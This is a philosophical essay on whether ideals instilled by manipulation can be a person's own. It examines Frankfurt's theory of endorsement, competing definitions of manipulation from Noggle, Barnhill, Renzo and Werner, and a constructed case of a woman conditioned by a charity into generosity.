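# Manipulated ideals, authenticity, and whose preferences should count

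## Autonomy, authenticity and a test case

A person has personal autonomy when she governs her life by her own motives and is competent to do so. Respect for autonomy explains much of why a doctor needs an adult patient's consent, and why knowing what is good for someone does not entitle other people to run her life. Immanuel Kant made a related idea central to moral philosophy in the eighteenth century when he held that a rational will gives the moral law to itself. John Stuart Mill was more interested in individual character, and wrote that a person whose desires are not his own has no character, "no more than a steam engine has a ...". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* dates the contemporary discussion to the 1970s, when Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to say which of a person's decisions deserve protection from interference, and why.

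Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by trickery, pressure or getting round a person's reasoning. It seems an obvious threat to autonomy. In the usual examples, the result is bad for the victim, who buys something she does not need or joins a cult. But manipulation can also leave someone with an ideal that most people would admire. Can that ideal be her own? And does the answer settle the standing of the preferences that come with it, meaning how much weight they should have in judging what is good for her, in assessing her consent, or in making a collective decision?

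### Desires, preferences, values and ideals

To desire something is to be drawn towards it to some degree, which implies little else. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, points out that "she wants to do it" can be true of someone who feels nothing at the prospect, who does not know that she wants to, or who would rather die than do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, whereas a desire concerns a single thing. Someone can prefer the dentist's drill to an abscess without desiring the drill in any ordinary sense.

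In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) draws on Plato to distinguish wanting something from valuing it, which involves judging it good. On this view, people want whatever they judge good, but they also want many things without judging them good. How strongly someone wants a thing can also differ from how much they value it. Suppose a man thinks nothing matters more this week than flying to see his dying father, but a phobia of aeroplanes keeps him at home. We would not conclude from this that he valued staying at home more. Watson uses this difference to explain how an intentional action can still be unfree, which happens when the agent's own motives stop him from getting what he most values.

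An ideal differs from other values in that a person uses it to guide and judge her life. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, Strawson (1961) wrote that people make for themselves "pictures of ideal forms of life". His examples include devotion to the service of others, personal honour and the cultivation of luxury. He thought such pictures were unstable, because sharply conflicting ones can captivate the same person at different times, even from one hour to the next. Many people value good cooking without holding it as an ideal, and they think no worse of themselves after a poor dinner. A few people see cooking well as part of how a life should go, so they regard a poor dinner as a small failure of character.

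Ideals also generate preferences. Someone devoted to relieving poverty may prefer a small flat to a large one because she can give the difference in rent to people who need it more. Without the ideal, that preference loses its point, so any doubt about whether the ideal is hers seems to extend to the preference. The doubt doesn't affect preferences that don't depend on the ideal, such as her liking for tea over coffee.

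### What it means to call a motive one's own

Philosophers call a desire, value or ideal authentic when it is the person's own in the sense that self-government requires. This is narrower than the trivial sense in which every desire in a person's head is hers, since nobody else has it. Authenticity also differs from sincerity, since a brainwashed convert may be as sincere as anyone.

The narrower sense is hard to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains why with a political comparison. When an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, it is clear enough who is bullying whom, because the two parties have separate powers and points of view. A person overpowered by her own motives is only one party, so an account of authenticity has to say what makes some of her motives external to her when all of them are in her own mind. Scanlon's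 *Reasons and Passions* credits Frankfurt's 1971 article with renewing attention to this question of when an action or mental state "belongs" to a person.

Upbringing and culture shape everyone's values, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) observes, so if a value were a person's own only when she created it from nothing, nobody would be autonomous. Approval is also too strict a test of whether a motive is her own, because people have authentic traits, such as a quick temper, that they do not fully approve of. Requiring only that she acknowledge the motive as part of herself is too weak, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), since an addict can acknowledge his addiction in that sense. Frankfurt's own account, which appeals to what a person wants her desires to be, has to avoid these difficulties.

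### Conditions on autonomy

Autonomy has two parts, authenticity and competence. Competence covers the capacity to reason and control oneself, and freedom from debilitating disorders and systematic self-deception. A person can have either part without the other. A cult member may plan skillfully for aims the cult implanted, while someone whose values are his own may be too depressed to act on them. Both parts differ from freedom of action. A prisoner of conscience cannot do what she wants, but the convictions that put her in prison may still be her own.

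Some theorists set less demanding conditions for autonomy. Sarah Buss, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes as minimalist, bases the distinction on whether a person is healthy or suffers from an affliction such as intense pain, depression or obsession. Uma Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. Narayan wanted to limit the state's excuses for interfering in people's lives, and her definition suits that purpose. Read strictly, however, it allows many manipulated choices to qualify as autonomous, because a manipulator can change what someone cares about without impairing or coercing her.

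Autonomy can be local or global. A smoker who cannot stop is not autonomous with respect to cigarettes, but he may govern the rest of his life well, and most people would call him an autonomous person. Diana Meyers adds that someone can be skilled at deciding what to do in particular situations but much less skilled at deciding large matters, such as whether to have children or pursue a career. Whether a particular ideal is authentic is a local question, but it is hard to keep local because an ideal affects so many of a person's other choices.

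How much autonomy a theory should demand depends on what the theory is for. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of someone who is responsible, independent and able to speak for herself. Any plausible account must grant it to most adults, because equal political standing and protection against paternalism, among other things, depend on it. Ideal autonomy is the goal of being as authentic and as free of distorting influence as possible, which perhaps nobody reaches. (Here "ideal" describes a degree of autonomy, not the ideals a person holds.) Someone who learns that one of her values has a disreputable origin may therefore have fallen short of ideal autonomy but still have the full standing that basic autonomy gives her.

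The dispute most relevant to admirable ideals is over whether autonomy depends on the content of a person's values. On a content-neutral account, a person can hold any value autonomously if she came to accept it, or now relates to it, in the right way. Defenders like this because it keeps self-rule distinct from what Paul Benson calls "right-rule". On their view, a person can govern herself badly, and other people may not override her merely because she has chosen badly. Substantive accounts build values into the conditions for autonomy. Weak versions require certain attitudes to oneself, such as self-respect. Strong versions either rule out some contents, so that nobody could autonomously prefer to be a slave, or require that the agent be able to recognise moral requirements.

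Susan Wolf uses the case of JoJo to argue for a requirement of this last kind. JoJo is the son of a sadistic tyrant and grows up sharing his father's values completely. He endorses his own desires and acts as he really wants to act. Wolf still thinks he is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Critics reply that views of this type confuse personal autonomy with moral autonomy and set a standard that is too high for ordinary people.

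On a content-neutral account, then, a manipulated ideal is no more authentic for being good. On a substantive account, its goodness can help, but only to a limited extent. Most substantive conditions are only some of the conditions that autonomy requires, so an ideal that meets them may still fail the others.

### Authenticity, responsibility and goodness

JoJo's case raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether his values are his own, whether he is to blame for acting on them, and whether they are good. Wolf connects the first two through JoJo's inability to see whether his values are good. This is a substantial claim about autonomy, and other philosophers reject it.

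An ideal's authenticity does not determine whether it is good. A torturer's ideal can be authentic, and a generous ideal is still generous if it is inauthentic. Lucas Swaine argues that on most accounts personal autonomy is compatible with morally heinous acts. He regards this as a reason to replace it with "ethical autonomy", a form of self-rule regulated by moral character that would therefore be valuable without qualification. One can accept his premise and draw the milder conclusion that autonomy is one good thing among several. The distinction between authenticity and goodness holds either way.

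Authenticity and responsibility are distinct, though they are harder to separate because many people ask whether a motive was someone's own in order to decide whether to blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks in its discussion of personal autonomy that someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still run her own life, yet not be to blame when she does wrong. Conversely, if a man knowingly takes a drug that will make him violent for an evening, his victims can hold him responsible even though the violent impulses may be quite alien to him.

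Frankfurt describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it faded. The addict's will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him, and he may be morally responsible for taking the drug. (As Greenspan notes, Frankfurt does not treat free will as a condition of moral responsibility.) In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately made this man an addict. He suggests that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick a switch at the same moment may both be fully responsible for the light going on. If he is right, blaming a manipulator does not by itself reduce the responsibility of the person manipulated. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, but the reasoning at least shows that the fact of manipulation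 does not settle whether the manipulated person is responsible.

### Irene

Another drawback of JoJo's case as a test is that his upbringing and its results were both terrible, so it is hard to tell which one readers are reacting to. A case with a bad process and a good result makes it possible to separate their effects.

Irene cares for little beyond her own comfort. Without her knowledge, a charity conditions her over several months to associate pictures of people in need with warmth and interest, and her own luxuries with unease. It never offers her a reason to change. By the end she is wholeheartedly devoted to relieving poverty. She gives away much of her salary, judges her days by what she has done for people poorer than herself, and is glad to be someone who cares about this. Her reasoning is as good as it ever was. She compares aid programmes carefully, keeps her job and answers objections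 sensibly. The case leaves open how she would react if she found out about the conditioning.

Her devotion is an ideal in the full sense, and no part of her resists it the way the unwilling smoker resists his craving. Because her competence is intact, any problem with her autonomy must lie elsewhere. There is little doubt that relieving poverty is a good thing to care about, but that does not settle whether the devotion is hers or whether she deserves credit for the money she gives. Whether the charity wronged her is a separate question, since it may have treated her outrageously and still have left her with an ideal that is now her own.

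Each of three variants changes one feature of the story.

| Version | How Irene changes | What she becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Covert conditioning by the charity | Devoted to relieving poverty |
| Persuasion | Argument and experience | Devoted to relieving poverty |
| Cruelty | The same covert conditioning | Devoted to dominating and humiliating others |
| Illness | A disease, with nobody behind it | Devoted to relieving poverty |

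In the persuasion variant, the charity still wants to win Irene over, but it does so openly. Its staff argue with her, she checks their figures, and she spends time with families who cannot pay for heating. She ends up in the same state as in the original case and makes the same donations. The two cases differ only in how she acquired the ideal, so anyone who judges them differently must think that authenticity depends on the past as well as on how her attitudes fit together now. The comparison is imperfect because conditioning is hidden from Irene and also bypasses her reasoning, and the persuasion variant removes both features at once.

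The cruelty variant keeps the process the same but changes the content of the ideal. Irene is just as wholehearted and clear-headed, but she now admires power over weaker people. If the generous ideal seems to someone to be Irene's own and the cruel one seems an intrusion, the process cannot explain the difference. Either the content of an ideal affects whose it is, as strong substantive accounts hold, or moral approval has influenced the judgment about ownership. A manipulator who wanted a cruel Irene would presumably have worse motives than the charity, but the comparison must exclude those motives because they concern the manipulator rather than Irene.

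In the illness variant, a brain disease changes what Irene finds moving, over the same months and with the same result, but leaves her reasoning unharmed. Her capacity to assess the new ideal plays no more part in producing it than it did under conditioning. The difference is that nobody intended the change, so comparing the two cases tests whether the manipulator matters. If being subject to another person's will is what threatens autonomy, the ill Irene should be more autonomous than the conditioned one. If the problem is that the change bypassed her reasoning, the verdict should be the same for both. On Buss's account, the question is instead whether the disease counts as an affliction when its only effect on Irene is to make her generous.

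## What makes an influence manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an everyday case. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or undermine her confidence so that she relies on his advice. These are ordinary forms of manipulation, unlike conditioning someone for months, and most attempts to define manipulation are meant to cover them.

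### Ordinary and global manipulation

When philosophers discuss free will, they imagine cases of global manipulation, in which a god or a neuroscientist reprograms most of a person's mind, including her values, and ask whether she still acts freely. Some philosophers argue that she does not, and that a person in a deterministic universe is like her in the relevant respects. De Marco and Cyr start from a pair of Alfred Mele's cases and compare two explanations of why such manipulation might remove responsibility. The first is that it bypasses the victim's capacities, and the second is that there is a manipulator. The illness variant of Irene's case helps distinguish these explanations because it has no manipulator.

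The original Irene case falls somewhere between ordinary and global manipulation. The charity changes what she cares about most, which a guilt trip rarely does, but it leaves her reasoning intact. The case also assumes that conditioning works much better than it probably does. Few philosophers have examined the relation between the two kinds of manipulation, so it would be rash to assume that a verdict about Irene also applies to someone whose friend has flattered her. Still, the effects of ordinary tactics could presumably add up. Years of praise for being the generous one in the family might leave someone with much the same ideal as Irene's.

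Not all manipulation changes the person. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, imagines a parent who does not want to go camping until the other parent asks the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and refusing would now disappoint them. In Renzo's contrast, armies that put civilians in front of their soldiers give the enemy a new reason not to shoot, while people who brainwash a child soldier implant new values or goals. If the charity had merely arranged for Irene's employer to publish everyone's donations, she would have had a new reason to give but no new ideal.

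### Bypassing reason and hidden influence

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, and what the charity did to Irene. But it misses nearly everything on Irving's list. A guilt trip, for example, gives Tonya something to think about, perhaps for days, before she gives in.

Widening the definition to cover any non-rational influence on someone's deliberation would count too much as manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can move people who learn nothing new from them, and an applicant who dresses smartly for an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify. Asking someone to imagine being treated the way she treats others also appeals to feeling, and moral education would be difficult without it. We could count suitable emotional appeals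 as rational, but then we would need to know which ones are suitable, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection and gaslighting, and explains why manipulation might threaten autonomy, since people cannot reflect critically on an influence they do not notice. But a lot of manipulation is obvious. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil and her father spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing and how it works. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is not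 hiding any intention.

The hidden-influence definition counts Irene's conditioning as manipulation, as expected, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Suppose the charity had written to her halfway through to explain the conditioning, and it had kept working just as well. The influence would no longer have been hidden, but it is hard to believe it would have stopped being manipulation.

### Trickery, pressure and combinations of the two

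Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) begins from the idea that manipulators lead their victims astray, as Iago does Othello. A manipulator operates the psychological "levers" of belief, desire and emotion, each of which has its own norms. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should conform to what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most in the situation. On this view, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's attitudes fall short of these norms.

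The trickery view separates similar cases well. Barnhill pairs Janice's cancelled holiday with a story in which Janice has embezzled money, her father tells her repeatedly that it was wrong, and she feels guilty and returns it. Her father uses guilt in both cases, but he manipulates her only in the holiday case, because there she has nothing to feel guilty about. Nagging is harder to explain on this view, because the parent who finally buys the phone need not have acquired a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

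Barnhill also thinks Noggle's definition covers too much. She invents two stories in which President George W. Bush is unsure about harsh security policies. In one, Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a man who takes tough decisions. In the other, Karl Rove tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. Deciding such matters by electoral advantage also falls short of an ideal, but Barnhill does not think Rove manipulates him. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in ways that are typically against the target's self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. The word "typically" lets her count a nurse as manipulating a stubborn patient when she flirts with him to get him to take his heart medicine, even though he benefits from taking it.

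Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their example is a doctor who makes it clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail but not pure misdirection, in which the victim feels no pressure. Irene felt no pressure either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

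An obvious response is to join the two ideas with an "or". Joel Rudinow's definition requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target, so it covers both Iago and the teenager. But it does not explain why such different tactics belong to one kind. It also fits Irene's case awkwardly, because the charity told her nothing false and her only weakness was that she could be conditioned, as human beings can. Patricia Greenspan suggests instead that manipulation has elements of both coercion and deception, but some cases seem to involve only pressure and others only trickery.

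Noggle has since tried to find what trickery and pressure have in common. In his 2025 Mistake Account, he argues that both induce mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty attitude, while pressure induces the target to act against her own better judgment. It isn't clear that all pressure works this way. If Irving threatens to end the friendship, Tonya may sensibly judge that the friendship is worth more to her than getting her way.

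Others have given up on defining manipulation by necessary and sufficient conditions. Felicia Ackerman thinks the concept involves many features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, and that there is no fact about exactly which combinations suffice. Barnhill is tempted by this view but still offers her own definition.

### Renzo on exploiting a person's agency

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, argues that manipulators need their victims' agency rather than bypass it. Iago's plan, for example, works only because Othello draws conclusions and acts on them. On Renzo's account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she doesn't fully succeed in responding to them.

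She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Suppose that, in Irene's selfish days, a colleague had got her to give to famine relief by hinting that the whole office thought she was stingy. She had reason to give, but she gave to protect her reputation. Renzo's account lets him call this manipulation even though the outcome was good. He similarly says that someone who manipulates another person for her own benefit makes her happiness his end, but still imposes that end on her instead of treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

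The conditioned Irene is a harder case for Renzo. Conditioning did not work through her reasoning, so the charity probably did not exploit her agency in his sense when it changed her. Afterwards she gives because poor people need the money, which seems to be the right reason. Renzo could reply that she fell short earlier, because she came to care about poverty without responding to any reason to care about it.

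Whether that reply succeeds depends on what Irene's reasons were. If everyone has moral reasons to relieve poverty, she had them all along and the charity made her respond to them better. If a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about, the selfish Irene may have had little reason to change, and the charity led her away from the reasons she had. The encyclopedia raises this as a general difficulty for definitions that appeal to reasons, since reasons may be moral or prudential, objective or subjective.

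### Can a sincere charity manipulate?

A similar choice arises for the trickery view, which has to say by whose standards an attitude is faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs Noggle's 1996 answer. Noggle doubted that there are objective standards for things like appropriate emotion, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the standards were the target's own, an influencer who did not know them could not tell whether he was manipulating her. Noggle therefore settled on the influencer's standards, which also make manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

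The charity sincerely believes that people should feel warmth towards those in need and unease about their own luxuries. It is moving Irene's attitudes closer to what it considers ideal, so on Noggle's definition it may not be manipulating her. This exemption depends on sincerity, not on whether the ideal is good, so in the cruelty variant, people who sincerely admired domination could claim it too. Noggle accepted this kind of result. He held that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is appropriate does not act manipulatively when he incites it.

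Even so, the charity might be guilty of manipulation by its own standards. For a time, the conditioning must have given Irene desires that did not match what she believed she had reason to do, and Noggle's norms for desire exclude distortion by conditioning. The charity may also think conditioning is a bad way to acquire an ideal, in which case it leads her astray in that respect. If it sees nothing wrong with the method, it has a defence, but a strange one, because a charity would then be less manipulative if it cared less about how people acquire their ideals.

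Werner presses this point with Egon, a character who values only satisfying his own desires and believes that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve him. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but on the account Werner is criticising he can never manipulate anyone, because he never moves them away from what he takes to be ideal. Werner observes that we normally expect a self-centred person to be more manipulative, not less.

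The definition also counts innocent behaviour as manipulation. Werner describes a racist school principal who thinks that a student from an oppressed group ought to remain uneducated. On one occasion, out of professional habit, he is more helpful and informative than he thinks appropriate, and so leads her away from what he considers her ideal condition. It would be odd to say that he manipulates her by teaching her something. Likewise, in the persuasion variant of Irene's case, if one of the charity's staff privately thought that only fools care about poverty, his accurate figures and fair arguments would count as manipulation.

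Werner's other objection is that the definition gives incomplete guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others. They have to judge by their own standards what is ideal for the other person. If the charity imagines itself in Irene's position with its own values, it will conclude that she should be devoted to the poor, but if it imagines having all of her values, it will conclude that she should be left in comfort. The definition does not specify how far the charity should replace its own values with hers.

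Changing whose standards count does not help much. By an objective standard, the charity improved Irene's attitudes, so it gets the same exemption on firmer grounds, and only the cruel conditioners lose theirs. Her own standards changed during the conditioning, so the verdict depends on whether we ask the old Irene or the new one. (Noggle later suggested using objective standards for public policy and the influencer's for personal ethics, which Werner thinks would pull the two uses of the word apart.)

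The charity looks much worse under definitions that consider its method. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators do not care whether their method reveals reasons to the target, a description that might also fit some AI systems. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Under both definitions, the charity manipulated Irene by conditioning her, no matter how sincere it was or how good the result. This seems the better verdict, because a definition that excused the charity would still leave the problem that Irene acquired her ideal without any chance to assess it.

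### A wrongful influence and an inauthentic result

Even if the charity manipulated Irene and wronged her, her devotion may still be her own. A surgeon who repairs a patient's knee without her consent wrongs her, but the knee is still hers. Ideals may differ from knees in this respect, but showing that they do requires an argument.

Many explanations of why manipulation is wrong concern the influencer's conduct. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives both Kantian and welfarist grounds. The Kantian grounds include the insult to a person's dignity and the failure to respect her autonomy, though one can fail to respect someone's autonomy without destroying it. The welfarist grounds are that outsiders substitute their own choices for those of someone who probably knows more about her life. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right.

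An influence can be objectionable even when its result is authentic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The decision was her own, but there is still something wrong with what Irving did, even if it was justified overall, because it would have been better to help her some other way. The reverse also seems possible. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may do nothing wrong on balance, even though the terrorist's choice to reveal it may not really have been her own.

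Sarah Buss goes further and argues that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. Manipulators typically leave their victims to make their own choices, and she thinks an autonomous person would not reject every manipulative influence, since such influences are common in courtship. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve ends they have autonomously chosen. That may be true, but it applies only when the ends are already their own, and it is doubtful whether Irene's end is her own.

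To show that her devotion is inauthentic, we would need a further premise about what makes an ideal a person's own. One candidate is that nobody can authentically hold a value she acquired in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess it. If that is right, Irene's generosity would also be inauthentic in the case where illness caused it, even though nobody had wronged her.

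## Frankfurt's account of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt denies that bypassing makes an ideal inauthentic. On his view, a motive is a person's own because of her current attitude to it, whatever caused the motive or the attitude. He first set this out in his 1971 article on freedom of the will and revised it for some thirty years. Watson's *Free Will* (1982) reprints the article with critical comments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Frankfurt was not explicitly giving an account of autonomy. Writers on autonomy adopted his theory as a model of it.

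### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go for a run or eat another slice of cake. People have many at once, and Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the one that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A person's will in this sense can differ from what she intends. If a man firmly intends to get up at six but stays in bed, his will is to stay in bed, because that is the desire he acts on.

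A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might even arrange things so that he couldn't. Another man, by contrast, wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because he wants a particular desire to be his will.

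Frankfurt thinks that only a creature with second-order volitions is a person. He calls creatures without them wantons. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act like them. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is literally his. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. A third addict, the willing addict, wants his craving to move him. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have acted on any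 other desire.

Second-order volitions need not involve effort or deliberation. Some people are kind whenever they want to be, without any struggle. These volitions also need no moral basis, since Frankfurt allows in his 1971 article that someone may form them capriciously and on any grounds. The generosity of an ideal therefore gives it no special status in his account.

This account is about desires, but it extends naturally to ideals. Someone whose ideal is honesty wants her desire to tell the truth to defeat her desire to be liked. In the later *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) traces the ability to care about things, as opposed to merely wanting them, to the same capacity to stand back from one's desires. He also argues that a desire a person rejects gives her no reason to act. If he suddenly felt a desire to kill the son he loves, it would give him no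 reason to do so, not even a weak one that his love outweighed. So a preference that is external to someone in this sense, rather than her own, has no place in her deliberation.

### Where the higher orders stop

A second-order desire is itself only a desire, so it is not obvious why it should have any authority over first-order desires. If a first-order desire becomes mine because a second-order desire favours it, the second-order desire seems to need the support of a third-order desire, and so on. Watson objects that a person may have second-order volitions without caring about them, in which case he is still a wanton, but with respect to his second-order volitions.

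Frankfurt had expected a worry like this, and in 1971 he replied that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson called the reply arbitrary, since refusing to consider higher-order desires does not explain why one may stop. Taylor (2010) makes the difficulty more concrete in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* with an addict called Wanda. Her addiction produces both her craving and her wish to be moved by it, and she has no third-order desire about that wish. But the willing addict may not have one either, which leaves unexplained why he has committed himself and she has not.

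By 1987 Frankfurt agreed that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt now compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total for ever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she has no reason to expect a different answer. A person can likewise stop examining a desire when she believes that further inquiry would not change her mind. Her decision in favour of the desire then makes it fully her own.

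David Velleman then described a decision that did not seem to belong to the person who made it. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, getting annoyed, raising his voice and leaving in anger. On reflection, he realises that old grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and he thinks that what he said came from his resentment rather than from him. Taylor adds that a compulsion could presumably produce a decision too.

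In 1992 Frankfurt gave up the search for a special mental act that could stop the regress. He then held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. Since this is a lack of interest rather than a further attitude, it needs no higher-order attitude to support it.

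Frankfurt uses the idea of wholeheartedness to address conflicts among a person's second-order desires. In 1971 he had said that such a conflict, if unresolved, could leave someone a helpless bystander to his own motives. A wholehearted person is satisfied that certain desires should move her and that others should not, though she may still have the others. An unwilling addict can therefore be wholehearted if he is settled in rejecting his craving. Someone is ambivalent, however, if he accepts as his own both a desire to commit himself to a career and a desire not to.

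Velleman doubted that this was a healthy ideal. One of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, both loved and hated his father, and Velleman thought he became ill because he would acknowledge only the love. Frankfurt answered that a person can reject a desire without repressing it, since repression hides the desire in the unconscious. This was a fair answer, although Frankfurt later wrote that people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against desires they find unacceptable.

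Satisfaction seems to stop the regress, but it is hard to say what it is. It has to come from a person's understanding and evaluation of her own condition, because otherwise a wanton who had never thought about his desires would count as satisfied. Yet if her reflection ended in a judgment that no change was needed, we could ask whether she identified with that judgment. Taylor doubts that people often reflect in a way that avoids both problems. Such reflection may be more common than he thinks. A nurse might wonder for weeks whether she still wants to be a nurse, then lose interest in the question without reaching a verdict. Peeters objects that such a passive state fits badly with Frankfurt's idea that people actively make their desires their own.

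### Acknowledging, approving and accepting

The word "identification" is also ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging that one has a desire, which even the unwilling addict does with his craving. It can also mean approving of the desire, which would keep a quick temper from counting as a person's own if he regrets it. Gerald Dworkin had also required identification, but he dropped the requirement partly because of objections like these.

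Frankfurt kept the idea of endorsement but changed what it involved. In 2002 he explained that he meant acceptance, which implies nothing about what the person thinks of the desire. People can accept something about themselves in "weary resignation", as he put it in lectures published in 2005. They are willing for it to represent them, and they make no determined effort to dissociate themselves from it. A bad-tempered man may accept his temper with regret, whereas the unwilling addict knows he has a craving but keeps fighting it. Frankfurt also describes acceptance as the default, so natural that we rarely notice it, with exceptions that include obsessive thoughts and sudden rages.

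On this account, the quick temper is a person's own, but so is a desire that someone accepts merely because they have given up. Taylor's example is Derek, who decides during a depression that he is "just a quitter", accepts his desire to leave his profession, and leaves. When the depression lifts, he says he was not himself. If he was satisfied with his acceptance at the time, Frankfurt has to say the desire was truly Derek's.

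Frankfurt's own example of a mother who plans to give up her child for adoption raises a related problem. When the moment comes, she finds that she can't do it. It is natural to say that the desire to keep the child was hers all along, even while she resisted it. If so, she discovered that the desire was hers rather than making it hers by accepting it. And if people can resist a desire that is their own, they can presumably also accept one that isn't.

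### When a manipulator changes the higher-order attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from infancy, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. Requiring decisiveness or satisfaction would not help, because a skilled conditioner could produce those too.

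In Taylor's version of the objection, members of a cult abduct a man called Brian and hold him in their remote community. Over several years, the leader alters Brian's desires until he no longer wants to leave. Brian then makes a new will leaving everything to the leader instead of his relatives, and he identifies completely with his desire to do so. Taylor finds it intuitively clear that Brian is not morally responsible for changing his will, and that the higher-order desire behind the change is in an important sense not his own.

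Frankfurt disagrees, and according to Taylor he had held the same view since 1975. In 2002 he wrote that a manipulator may provide someone "not merely with particular feelings and thoughts but with a new character", and that the person is then morally responsible for the choices and actions that result from this character. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or the deliberate designs of other people.

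In the lectures, Frankfurt argues that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them. They do this when they identify with some of their dispositions, whether or not they caused themselves to have them. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that their own voluntary behaviour produced them. For Frankfurt, what counts is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". So if someone who caused his own bad habits renounces them and struggles conscientiously against them, he is no longer responsible for their persisting, though he remains responsible for having started them.

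These passages are mostly about responsibility, and a person can be responsible for acting on a motive that is not authentic. But Frankfurt explains authenticity in the same way. He writes that when we accept our attitudes, we take responsibility for them as "authentic expressions of ourselves". So he seems committed to saying that Brian's desire to enrich the leader is Brian's own.

Frankfurt's account has much in its favor. Since upbringing shapes everyone's values, an unchosen cause cannot by itself disqualify a value. Many philosophers think that Brian's history excuses him, but also that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They have to explain why conditioning excuses people when other causes do not. Frankfurt does not have to. His account also leaves people some say in what they become. A woman who grew up in a strict sect may still love its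 music and its habit of looking after strangers. She can keep both without first showing that her parents taught her fairly.

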